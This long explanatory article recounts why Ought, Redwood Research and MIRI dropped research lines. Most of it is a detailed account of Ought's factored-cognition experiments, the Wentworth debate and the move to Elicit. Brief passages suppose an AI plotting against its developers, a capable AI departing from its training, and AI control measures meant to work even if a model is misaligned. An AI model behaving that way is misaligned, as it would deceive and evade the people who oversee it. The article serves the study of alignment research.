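# Why alignment nonprofits dropped research lines: Ought, Redwood Research and MIRI

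## The organisations, the research lines and what counts as dropping one

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Engineers train modern systems by gradient descent rather than writing goals into the code. Gradient descent adjusts a very large set of internal numbers in small steps until the system's behaviour scores well in training. Alignment is difficult partly because a system can score well for reasons its makers did not have in mind. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, compared this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but the humans it produced invented birth control. Soares feared that a very capable AI would depart from its training in much the same way.

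Three of the small nonprofits working on AI alignment, Ought, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have each stopped or shrunk research that was once central to their plans. Other researchers still pursue related ideas, and whether they should take these changes as a warning depends on why the three organisations made them.

### The three nonprofits

MIRI is the oldest of the three organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would be hard to align with human values, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name in 2013, worked for some years on foundational mathematics, and in 2017 added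 a set of more engineering-heavy research directions. Donors fund all of its work. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts grants from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, at over $14.7 million by July 2022, far more than from any other funder it lists. MIRI (2025) reports yearly spending of $5.4 million to $7.7 million for 2019 to 2024. Its latest funding has come from a wider group. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from a winter fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

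Andreas Stuhlmüller, formerly a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to build ways for machine learning to help people think. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists a $525,000 grant in May 2018, when Ought was still new. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant and meant it, together with separate money from its technical adviser Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to cover up to three new staff and one to three years of work. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1 million over two years, and its *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists a further $1,593,333 in January 2020, bringing the three grants to about $3.1 million.

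Redwood Research, a grant-funded nonprofit, is the youngest of the three. *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt) dates its start to mid-2021, when Buck Shlegeris and several colleagues gave up another project and turned to experiments on actual AI models. Perhaps six people worked there at first, all on one project. Redwood wanted to become the obvious place for AI safety researchers to go, and in December 2021 it ran a three-week machine learning bootcamp for about 40 people.

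### What they were working on

A research line is a sustained programme of work on one approach, larger than a single project or paper. Ought's line was factored cognition, which means solving a complex task by splitting it into small parts, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. The idea is attractive for alignment because an AI system might produce an argument too long or too specialised for anyone to check as a whole. If the checking can be split into small steps, people who couldn't judge the whole argument might still be able to judge each step, and their verdicts could be combined. This version is called factored evaluation.

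Two proposals for supervising powerful AI rely on something similar. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person breaks a question into parts, hands the parts to copies of a model, and trains a new model to imitate the combined result. In Debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Owain Evans (2020) explained in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that Ought was running experiments with people, without machine learning, to learn whether such proposals were viable.

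Redwood began with adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them so that it fails less often. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) were concerned with settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. A tiny in-distribution failure rate (the rate on ordinary, randomly drawn inputs) is not enough in those settings, because someone who looks for failures can still find them. Redwood's test case was a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) meant to block any story continuation in which somebody gets hurt.

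Its other line was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Redwood took this up in late 2021, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic shared unpublished work with it. Shlegeris describes the ambitious hope that good enough interpretability would let developers look inside an AI to see whether it was plotting against them, and decline to deploy it if it was.

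In MIRI's 2017 programme, Soares and his colleagues wanted to find new foundations for building AI, an alternative to gradient descent that would produce systems people could understand from the start. They tested their intuitions by writing software and chose not to publish the technical details, so outsiders have much less evidence for judging this line than for the other three.

### Ending a project, demoting a line, changing a purpose

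"Dropping" research can mean different things. In the mildest sense, a project ends because people finish the paper or lose patience with it, and the same organisation may go straight on to another project on the same approach. Redwood's injury classifier was a project of this kind. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) is Redwood's assessment of it, published that September. The project aimed to build a system that, as far as its builders could tell, never produced an injurious completion, and it fell short. That alone does not show whether Redwood had finished with adversarial training.

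A research line loses priority when the organisation moves its people and attention elsewhere, even if some of the work continues. MIRI (2020) announced such a change to its 2017 programme, which Soares said had "largely failed". Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the programme. Redwood's interpretability work lost priority more gradually. Shlegeris came to doubt it in December 2022, and the team spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage. The team then moved to AI control, meaning safety measures that should work even if the AI system is misaligned. Redwood remained an AI safety research group throughout.

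An organisation can also change its purpose, as MIRI did some years after demoting the 2017 programme. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public communication and policy change as the new top priority, with technical research continuing in a supporting role. According to the newsletter, MIRI made the change because its leaders had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. The failure of MIRI's own programme may well have contributed to that pessimism, but the change of purpose was a separate decision and needs its own explanation.

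Ought is the hardest of the three to classify, because its purpose shifted without a clear stopping point. Ought (2020) reported on an experiment in January of that year, looked forward to longer arguments with more layers, and did not announce an end to any of its work. In July, Ben Pace's AI Alignment Forum entry *Ought* (2020) still described the organisation as focused on factored cognition. Later Ought called itself "a product-driven research lab", yet the same web page promoted a *Factored Cognition Primer*, so the idea remained in use after the experiments on people had stopped. A later reader of Evans's post asked in the comments what had happened, and what it implied for alignment schemes built on factored cognition.

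| Research line | Started or reported | What changed, and when | Public document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought: factored cognition experiments with people | Results reported January 2020 | Emphasis moved to products after January 2020 | No end announced in the January 2020 report by Ought; the new emphasis appears in Ought's later description of itself |
| Redwood: adversarial training | Mid-2021 | Shortfall of the first project acknowledged, 17 September 2022 | Post by dmz, 17 September 2022 |
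| Redwood: mechanistic interpretability | Late 2021 | Doubts in December 2022; move to AI control during 2023 | Podcast by Shlegeris and Greenblatt, recorded more than a year after the move |
| MIRI: research directions begun in 2017 | 2017 | Lost priority, late 2020 | Year-end update by MIRI, 2020 |

### Reasons given at the time and reasons given later

The documents in the table vary widely in how long after the events they were written. A contemporaneous account gives the reason for a decision when the organisation makes it, and a retrospective account gives it later. The two kinds are prone to different errors, and combining them can produce a tidy explanation that nobody believed at any time.

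Accounts written at the time are valuable because they aren't shaped by hindsight, but the people writing them also had staff to keep and donors to reassure. Shlegeris now says that Redwood felt pressure in its early days to project strength and competence, partly because it was competing with Anthropic for hires, and that he regrets it. Redwood's early claims of success may therefore be overstated.

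People can be blunter in retrospect, but they also know how things turned out. In late 2021 Redwood's leaders thought the classifier project had gone pretty well, while on the podcast Shlegeris says it went "kind of surprisingly badly". Both can be honest reports, but only the earlier view can explain what Redwood did next in 2021. People can also be unsure of the order of events. Shlegeris places Redwood's insistence on comparing every method with the simplest alternative in the first half of 2023, but Greenblatt thinks it may have come slightly later. The timing matters because it bears on whether the insistence caused the retreat from interpretability or followed from it. Shlegeris also admits of the choice to take up interpretability at all, "I don't know what we were thinking at the time."

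In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make advanced AI safe. According to MIRI's fuller history, the founders set out in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. The difference matters little, but it shows how a summary written 25 years later can leave out a change of purpose.

### How much a disappointing result proves

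Even with the sequence of events settled, a disappointing result may say little about the approach behind it. A negative result is a finding that counts strongly against an approach. An inconclusive result is one that would be about as likely whether or not the approach is sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact:

P(sound | disappointment) = P(disappointment | sound) × P(sound) ÷ P(disappointment)

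Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives an approach a 50% chance of being sound, and a project based on it then disappoints. Suppose also that such a project has a 60% chance of disappointing if the approach is sound and an 80% chance if it is not. The overall probability of disappointment is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. The chance that the approach is sound falls from 50% to 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43%, so the disappointment is only weak evidence against the approach.

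If a sound approach would instead have disappointed only 5% of the time, the contributions become 0.025 and 0.40, and the chance that the approach is sound drops to 0.025 ÷ 0.425, or about 6%, which makes this a negative result. The two examples differ only in how likely a sound approach was to disappoint. The project may have gone equally badly in both, and an unsound approach was equally likely to disappoint in both. It would take about ten independent disappointments like the one in the first example to lower the chance as much as this one does.

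Failure is often not very surprising when a young organisation attempts something hard. An inexperienced team can botch a sound idea, and the models of the day may be too weak to show it working. A good method might also easily miss an ambitious target, such as the injury classifier, where dmz thought success would have been the first demonstration of its kind. In an extreme case, again with made-up figures, a sound approach passes a test 5% of the time and an unsound one 0.1% of the time. An observer who was 50% confident that the approach was sound would become 98% confident after a pass, but would drop only to 49% after a fail.

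An organisation can still be right to stop after a result like that, because it has to compare the approach with whatever else its people could be doing. A 43% chance that an idea is sound may not justify another two years of work if something better has turned up. So a sensible group's decision to quit is weak evidence that it had found a flaw.

Two questions therefore apply to each of the four lines. The first is whether a finding caused the change, or whether the organisation would have moved anyway because of money, a lack of staff or a more attractive idea. If a finding did cause it, the second is whether that finding is evidence against the approach, the team's execution or the tractability of alignment in general. A flaw in the approach should also stop a more skilled team with more time, whereas poor execution leaves the idea open for someone else to try. If alignment is too hard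 to solve in the time available, slow progress on one line is no reason to prefer its rivals.

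## Ought's experiments with human participants

From 2018 to early 2020, Ought ran experiments in which people did work it eventually hoped to give to AI models. They solved puzzles, answered reading questions or judged arguments, and each person was allowed to see only a small part of the problem. In the best documented experiment, from January 2020, Ought tested whether people who each saw a single step of an argument about a film review could together tell true claims from false ones.

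### Why Ought tested people

IDA and Debate both depend on splitting hard judgements into easy ones. Suppose that each copy of the model in IDA can answer only the questions a person could answer in ten minutes. Together the copies can attempt a larger question if it splits into ten-minute pieces and someone can combine the answers. Engineers then train a model on the combined answers and use copies of it in the next round. If some important questions cannot be split this way, the process stalls on them, and developers who want answers will be tempted to train models with less supervision.

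In Debate, each debater points to the part of the opponent's case that looks weakest, and the judge rules on that part, so nobody has to examine the full argument. The method can work only if every false conclusion rests on some step that a judge can recognise as bad.

These are assumptions about tasks and about human judges, so Ought could test them with people before AI models were good enough to take part. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the weakness of the models as its main reason for using people. Ought had tried GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on trivia questions that need several look-ups, such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system split each question, searched Google for the parts, combined the results and got about 30% of the questions right. On estimation problems, such as the combined weight of all the world's beards, the model's steps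 matched a human's 15% of the time. With a model this weak, a failed test of factored cognition would mostly have shown the model's limits.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called for researchers trained in psychology and experimental design to study the human side of alignment, and cited Ought's project as an earlier example of such work.

Stuhlmüller called factored cognition a research question and said it was not an approach to alignment on its own. Even if Ought's experiments had completely succeeded, someone would still have had to work out how to use factored cognition to train an aligned system.

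### Exam questions, puzzles and music reviews

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web app it had built for splitting questions into trees of subquestions. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A participant saw one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer the question there or pass subquestions to other people.

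Ought (2018) reports that a question that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. The time limit was part of the difficulty because it made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting the number of characters in each workspace's input and output. It also added "oracles", participants with full information and no limits, who could fill in the less interesting branches. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same people could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more time and practice, but doubted that these questions had tested the hard part of the problem.

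Ben Goldhaber ran a second experiment, Relay, with looser rules. Programmers worked for ten minutes at a time on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, then left their notes and code for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four.

Solving only four of 40 puzzles is less damning given how little time the players spent on them. The attempts add up to about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per puzzle, and Goldhaber and Owain Evans later estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work. In July 2020, Goldhaber and Evans wrote that they thought relay work by inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone, but they had made no rigorous comparison. Some players could not have solved the puzzles under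 any arrangement. Others inherited mistakes from strangers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and a one-line bug was still there at the end.

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and had them judge answers instead. Ought gave several reasons for the change. If an expert or a model can already produce a good answer, there is little point in rebuilding it from fragments. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Producing answers piece by piece also required enormous trees of subtasks. And a method for telling better answers from worse ones provides a reward signal for training a model, whereas a demonstration only shows the model one way to behave.

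The new experiments were a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong one. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between two more answers. The chain ended when a judge felt able to choose without asking another question.

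By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. After more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments spread over 22 people, one tree had still not reached a verdict. Ought responded with a version in which the two experts agreed to explore only one path and conceded the rest. It had also hoped that players would discover good questioning strategies by trying to win, but many of their tactics suited only the rules of this game. Even skilled players made mistakes, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote.

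Stuhlmüller said Ought kept its early trials small and used participants who knew the research because it wanted good feedback on the set-up more than data about factored cognition itself. The rules changed a great deal from week to week. He thought scaling up any earlier would have been a mistake, though he planned longer experiments with contractors instead of volunteers. The failures of 2018 and 2019 are therefore weak evidence about factored cognition, since Ought was still learning how to test it.

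In the next stage, Ought's own staff would devise the strategies and test them in smaller parts, starting with single-layer trees. One remaining suggestion from the game was to have the experts write a complete argument at the start, in a standard format, and then check it. The January 2020 experiment closely resembles that suggestion.

### The January 2020 experiment

William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Evans, Jungwon Byun and Stuhlmüller replaced the back-and-forth of the game with fixed arguments. For each trial they drew a random film review by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a "root claim" about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built the best case for the claim as a tree, with subclaims supporting the root and quotations supporting the subclaims. A different expert added rebuttals, which also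 had to be quotations, so the second expert could not explain in their own words what was wrong.

Ought prepared each tree at three depths. Depth 0 measured what people would guess from the claim alone. At depth 1, one judge saw an entire, very short argument. Ought divided an argument among several judges only at depth 2.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one judge saw | The root claim and nothing else | The root claim, quotations for it and quotations against it | Either one subclaim with quotations for and against it, or the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals |
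| Trees | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Steps to judge | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgements collected | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |

Judges gave a credence, which is a probability from 0% to 100%. Judges of a subclaim estimated how likely it was to be true, given the quotations. Judges of the root claim had to assume that every subclaim was true, then estimate how likely the root claim was. Ought built 51 trees and restricted its main analysis to the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Experts considered 24 of those 49 root claims true and 25 false.

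Ought turned the credences into a verdict with two adjustable numbers, a percentile *p* and a threshold *t*. For each step *s*, the rule takes the *p*-th percentile of the judges' credences, written Q_p(s). It accepts the root claim only if the weakest step clears the threshold:

accept the root claim if min over all steps *s* of Q_p(s) > *t*

A low percentile gives most weight to the sceptics, and the 50th percentile is the median. Because the rule depends only on the weakest step, one bad step is enough to reject an argument, however good the others are. Ought wanted this strictness because it cared more about precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) than about recall (the share of true claims that the method accepts).

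### One claim from review to verdict

One tree concerned a film that China had banned. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the rest of the world despite the ban. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

- the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history;
- the reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism;
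- the reviewer describes its politically charged reception;
- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Four sets of judges each compared one subclaim with its quotations, and a fifth set decided whether the four subclaims together established the root claim.

The root claim was false. The reviewer was pleased that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history, which had nothing to do with its politics. The judges could have accepted all four subclaims and still noticed, at the fifth step, that none of them connected the reviewer's excitement to the political statement, but they missed this. The second expert could not warn them, because the reviewer never wrote what they were not glad about.

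Ought examined its errors at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. This tree was among those wrongly accepted, so all five steps must have cleared 50%, but one judge spotting the gap, or different settings, could have changed the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four judges at the fifth step gave 55%, 60%, 75% and 90%. The 25th percentile of four credences lies three quarters of the way from the lowest to the second lowest, here 55 + 0.75 × 5 = 58.75%, so the step passes. If the most doubtful judge had spotted the gap and said 15%, the figure would have been 15 + 0.75 × 45 = 48.75%, and Ought would have rejected the whole tree. With the original four credences, the step would also have failed at the median with a threshold of 75%, since their median is 67.5%.

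### What the judges got right

At depth 0, the judges had no evidence and were guessing. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when Ought forced them to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Success at greater depth therefore could not have come from how true or false the claims sounded on their own.

The method beat chance over a range of settings at depths 1 and 2. For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

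| Best setting found afterwards | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Someone who called every claim false would have scored about 51%, so 69% is a real but modest improvement. The 69% is also inflated, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Depth 0, where the judges had no evidence, gives a rough idea of how much. The same search could recover only two true claims there, against nine or ten at the other depths, which suggests that the judges did learn something from the quotations.

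The experiment gave little sign that splitting the argument helped. The difference in accuracy between depths 1 and 2 was five percentage points, but with about 50 trees the margin of error was roughly 18 points either way. Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differed. This was the comparison that mattered for factored evaluation, because only at depth 2 did anyone have to combine verdicts on separate parts.

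The setting that worked best at depth 2 is also peculiar, because the 1st percentile of a handful of credences is almost the same as the lowest one. The rule therefore accepted a claim only if practically every judge of every step gave a credence above 23%. An average tree had about 32 judgements. If each judge had a 5% chance of carelessly giving a very low number, a sound tree with 32 judgements would be accepted about 19% of the time, and one with 17 judgements about 42% of the time. Ought did not hold the number of judgements per step constant, so some trees probably had to meet a stricter standard than others for no good reason.

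Small changes to the rule had large effects on precision and recall. At the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29%, precision was 90% and recall was 38%. Moving to the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% lowered precision to 60% and raised recall to 50%. At the median with a threshold of 75%, precision stayed at 60% and recall fell to 25%. The underlying problem was that people who saw the same claim and evidence gave widely different credences. Ought called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps.

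### Why the verdicts went wrong

Ought reviewed the mistakes at the middle setting (the 25th percentile and 50%). It counted nine false claims accepted, although its reported precision and accuracy for that setting imply eight. The judges had overlooked missing evidence, as with the banned film, in eight of the nine trees. The individual steps were too complicated, also in eight, and many trees had both faults.

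Other errors came from quotations that were misleading out of context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them rich "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Ought describes a general pattern in which a false claim *S* looks likely given a short quotation *q*, P(S | q) > 0.6, but very unlikely given the full text *t* as well, P(S | q, t) < 0.1. The context needed to correct the false impression could be spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal had room for only 200.

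The method also rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. A critic can make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without praising it in any one sentence, and a small tree of quotations can't convey that overall impression. Ought thought that some of these errors might come from fundamental limits of small trees, and it expected larger trees to do better.

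### Decomposition, judges or task

A disappointing score could mean that this kind of judgement doesn't split well, that the judges were careless or confused, or that film reviews were a poor choice of material. These explanations are hard to separate, chiefly because Ought did not include a condition in which one judge read an entire depth-2 tree. If such judges had also scored about 69%, the problem would lie in the quotations or the claims rather than the splitting, whereas a score of 95% would have shown that the splitting was the problem. The closest condition is depth 1, where one judge sees the whole argument, but that argument contains much less evidence.

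Noise was certainly part of the problem. Ought took the disagreement as a sign that participants didn't understand the task well enough, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. It had also revised the instructions during data collection, though it thought the changes made no meaningful difference. More judges and clearer instructions would reduce random scatter, but they would do less about the judges' shared habit of believing what they read, because a vote doesn't correct a mistake that all the voters make. For most steps, the judges' average credence was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately made up a false claim.

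Several other features of the experiment probably favoured the method. Ought's employees wrote the claims and the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. The claims stayed close to the text, so the results are weak evidence about conclusions that take longer reasoning. At depth 2, judges of a root claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims in addition to the rebuttals, twice as much supporting text as depth-1 judges had. Because Ought had few participants, many people judged more than one step of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this when scheduling, and threw out judgements from anyone who said that earlier steps had influenced them.

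Ought listed all these weaknesses in an appendix and proposed remedies. It wanted to decide on the analysis in advance, select claims independently of the trees, recruit more participants and allow rebuttals to include their own claims with evidence attached. It also hoped to show that depth-5 trees could handle far more claims than depth-2 trees, including claims about whole collections of books.

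Larger trees need much better judges, though. A tree with four branches at every level has five steps at depth 2 and 341 at depth 5. If errors are independent, a sound five-step tree passes under the weakest-link rule half the time when judges wrongly reject 13% of good steps. For a sound 341-step tree to pass as often, judges can wrongly reject only 0.2%. Debate avoids checking every step by exploring a single branch, but the result then depends on somebody choosing the right branch.

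The use of film reviews is another reason to doubt how far any result would generalize. Stuhlmüller admitted that his usual examples of decomposition involved "a bit of a sleight of hand", because they split concrete questions into concrete parts. For problems far beyond the abilities of the person in charge, people would in effect have to specify general procedures for learning and reasoning with concepts. He expected that to be harder, and perfect scores on Ebert's reviews would not have shown that anyone could do it.

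So the January 2020 result was inconclusive, because untrained judges working from 200-character quotations might easily have produced it even if factored evaluation is sound. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive". By August 2022, Ought had turned to building a research assistant. In a question-and-answer session that month, it recalled that its findings had seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task, and that after a failure it was hard to know whether the mechanism was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better.

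Using models has not yet removed the difficulty. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that debate could make supervisors more accurate but that models weren't very good at judging or debating. It predicted that the method would need a lot of human feedback.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the answer was clear without the experiments. In 2022 he published a deliberately uncharitable attack on problem factorisation, his term for the family of proposals that includes IDA and Debate. He warned that it conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view.

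His main evidence came from ordinary working life. The proposal behind IDA is in effect a huge bureaucracy in which everyone has a few minutes to work and can delegate to people below. He argued that real bureaucracies work badly, even though most of their staff are honestly trying to help, because few people are good at coordinating others and dividing work cleanly. He made a similar point about expertise. A business owner and a lawyer working together usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows the law, even though people have had a financial incentive to fix that for centuries.

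Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on a production line. But he argued that alignment contains many subproblems, and that the plan could fail if people cannot split even one of them without losing something essential. He therefore considered successful examples weak evidence for factored cognition, and thought its supporters had to show that people can split almost every important problem.

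Wentworth also cited Relay. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that progress rarely accumulated until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. This is his weakest evidence, because Relay did not require players to split a puzzle into independent parts and allowed little time for most of the puzzles. Another player recalled that some notes ran to ten pages with no clear next step, but that ten minutes was enough when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Wentworth did not discuss the film-review experiment, which was closer to the proposals he was criticizing.

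Stuhlmüller objected to the form of the piece. He argued that a one-sided rant leaves other people to correct its errors and work out a balanced position, and that it would be more cooperative for the writer to do that first. Wentworth accepted the criticism but thought the benefits of writing quickly outweighed it.

Dai disputed the analogy with institutions. He pointed out that in most economic theories, organisations are inefficient because their members want different things, whereas copies of one model would not be competing for promotion or credit. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Prices and credit carry information about what is worth doing, which even a perfectly loyal group needs. He added that in a very large tree, persuasive messages would spread upwards whether or not they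 were true, without anyone intending it.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said he had predicted Relay's poor results, so they gave him no reason to change his mind. For one of the harder puzzles, he had expected ten-minute shifts to take more than 50 times as long as working alone. He also listed ways in which AI systems would differ from a company. Identical copies would have less office politics. The number of workers could grow exponentially. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of IDA approximate an organisation of 2^100 agents. Designers would also need to work out a good protocol only once for all the copies, whereas a company has to train each employee.

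Wentworth was not persuaded by the point about size, since in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He accepted the point about protocols, and said that if so much depended on the protocol, testing it on people should be a high priority. Ought's experiments had only partly done this. Its contractors put in many hours during 2019, but the rules kept changing, and the judges in January 2020 followed instructions that Ought was still revising. Nobody had yet given one group of people a fixed protocol and enough time to get good at it.

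## Why Ought moved from experiments to building Elicit

Ought did not run that test. It finished its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019, and within a year it was building Elicit, a tool that started as an aid to forecasting and became a research assistant. Neither Ought nor its founders seem to have said publicly why the experiments stopped. The most likely reason is that the founders wanted to build something people would use and had found it hard to learn much from tests on people. They built factored cognition into the product, so they had not lost faith in it.

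### From film reviews to forecasts

When Ought announced Elicit on the Effective Altruism Forum in autumn 2020, it mentioned "wrapping up factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019" in half a sentence and gave no reason. The date is slightly odd, because Ought published its report on the film reviews in January 2020 and was still proposing larger trees and more participants. Most likely the judging ended in December, and Ought decided in the following months not to start again. Ought's list of its own publications, *Updates*, has 14 entries from 2018 to 2023, and none of their titles mentions an end to the experiments.

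The new subject was judgmental forecasting, in which people predict events from their understanding of the world because there is too little data to extrapolate from. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes how Alex Beal estimated the chance that the US Supreme Court would overturn Roe v. Wade if President Trump appointed a new justice. Beal split the question into parts and gave each a probability based on his beliefs about Trump and the court.

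In the first version of Elicit, the user did nearly all the thinking. A forecaster divided the possible outcomes into ranges and gave each a probability, and Elicit drew the resulting curve and showed what else those numbers implied. It accepted overlapping ranges and inconsistent beliefs. Ought planned to shift the work to the machine gradually. Elicit would first suggest factors the forecaster had missed, and eventually whole decompositions for the forecaster to accept or reject. Users would then be able to check parts of the reasoning even when they couldn't check all of it, as Ought had asked its judges to do in 2019.

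Ought also had a technical argument for choosing forecasts. A model trained to imitate people probably won't become much better than they are. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can go further but needs quick feedback, which a forecast about 2040 doesn't provide. To get past human ability on such questions, Ought expected to need factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate as well. It called all of these "yet unproven" and planned to use forecasting to test them. So nine months after the film-review report, Ought still wanted to test its old idea. *Delegate a forecast*, Ought's offer to make forecasts for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, described Elicit as an extension of its earlier work on delegating reasoning.

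In *Judgmental forecasting today*, Ought also wrote that "human work is too expensive", but this doesn't explain its move to Elicit, because it was referring to the cost of making good forecasts for everybody who might want one. Ought may have felt the same about paying people to judge arguments, but it didn't say so.

The forecasting tool did not last long. Jungwon Byun, who joined Stuhlmüller in 2019 and is considered Ought's other co-founder, discussed it in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 Latent Space podcast interview with both of them. She said that after a few months of helping people turn vague beliefs into probabilities, they realised that forecasters needed more research and were rarely held back by the probabilities themselves. Ought had given the same explanation in its August 2022 question-and-answer session for abandoning Ergo, its programming library for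 forecasters.

GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI released in mid-2020, was general enough to help with research. On 16 December 2020, Byun posted *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* as jungofthewon (2020), asking for volunteers to try the new version. Ought didn't yet know what the assistant should do. Its landing page had almost no information, and a form asked people why they had come. They overwhelmingly wanted help with literature reviews, which Ought had initially passed over because it expected many others to build tools for them. Stuhlmüller wrote the first prototype over a weekend. It returned claims from papers that were often irrelevant to the question, and the team printed out bad results and stuck them on the wall to shame themselves into improving it.

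In the 2024 interview, Byun dated the decision to build a product to the start of 2021. The documents from October and December 2020 show that Ought had made it earlier, though she may have meant the commitment to a research assistant. The later date would put the whole change after GPT-3 and make the model look like the cause, but by Byun's account, Ought was already working on the forecasting tool when GPT-3 came out.

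### Wei Dai's question

The judgement that Ought's experiments were inconclusive came from Wei Dai, not from Ought. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, he asked whether this was the final report on the subject, since Ought had talked about further experiments but then published nothing more. He also asked whether anyone knew "the story of what happened" and what it implied for alignment schemes of this kind. Two years later, his was still the only comment on the post.

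In its summary in the same post, Ought was more hopeful and expected other kinds of evidence, larger trees and different instructions to improve the results. Dai's verdict is a fair reading of the data, given the wide margins of error, but it isn't evidence of what Ought's leaders were thinking.

Ought came closest to explaining the move in the August 2022 session, when somebody asked why its approach was better than "working straight on alignment". In his reply, which appears in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Stuhlmüller described the early experiments as pure alignment research and said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. Ought could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and had little basis for preferring one. It didn't expect findings that depended so heavily on the task to hold up in a deployed system.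 He argued that with a product, Ought could see which tasks mattered and which research was likely to be useful. He thought many alignment researchers underrated this problem.

Stuhlmüller gave this answer two and a half years after the experiments had ended. He was arguing for product-driven research in general and did not say that this was why they ended. Still, his answer is first-hand, and Ought's reports from 2018 and 2019 show the difficulty he described, since Ought changed the task or the rules every few months.

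Another participant asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, apart from its use in Elicit. Byun replied that she wasn't sure, and Stuhlmüller then named people at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to work on it.

### Weak results, better models or a better route

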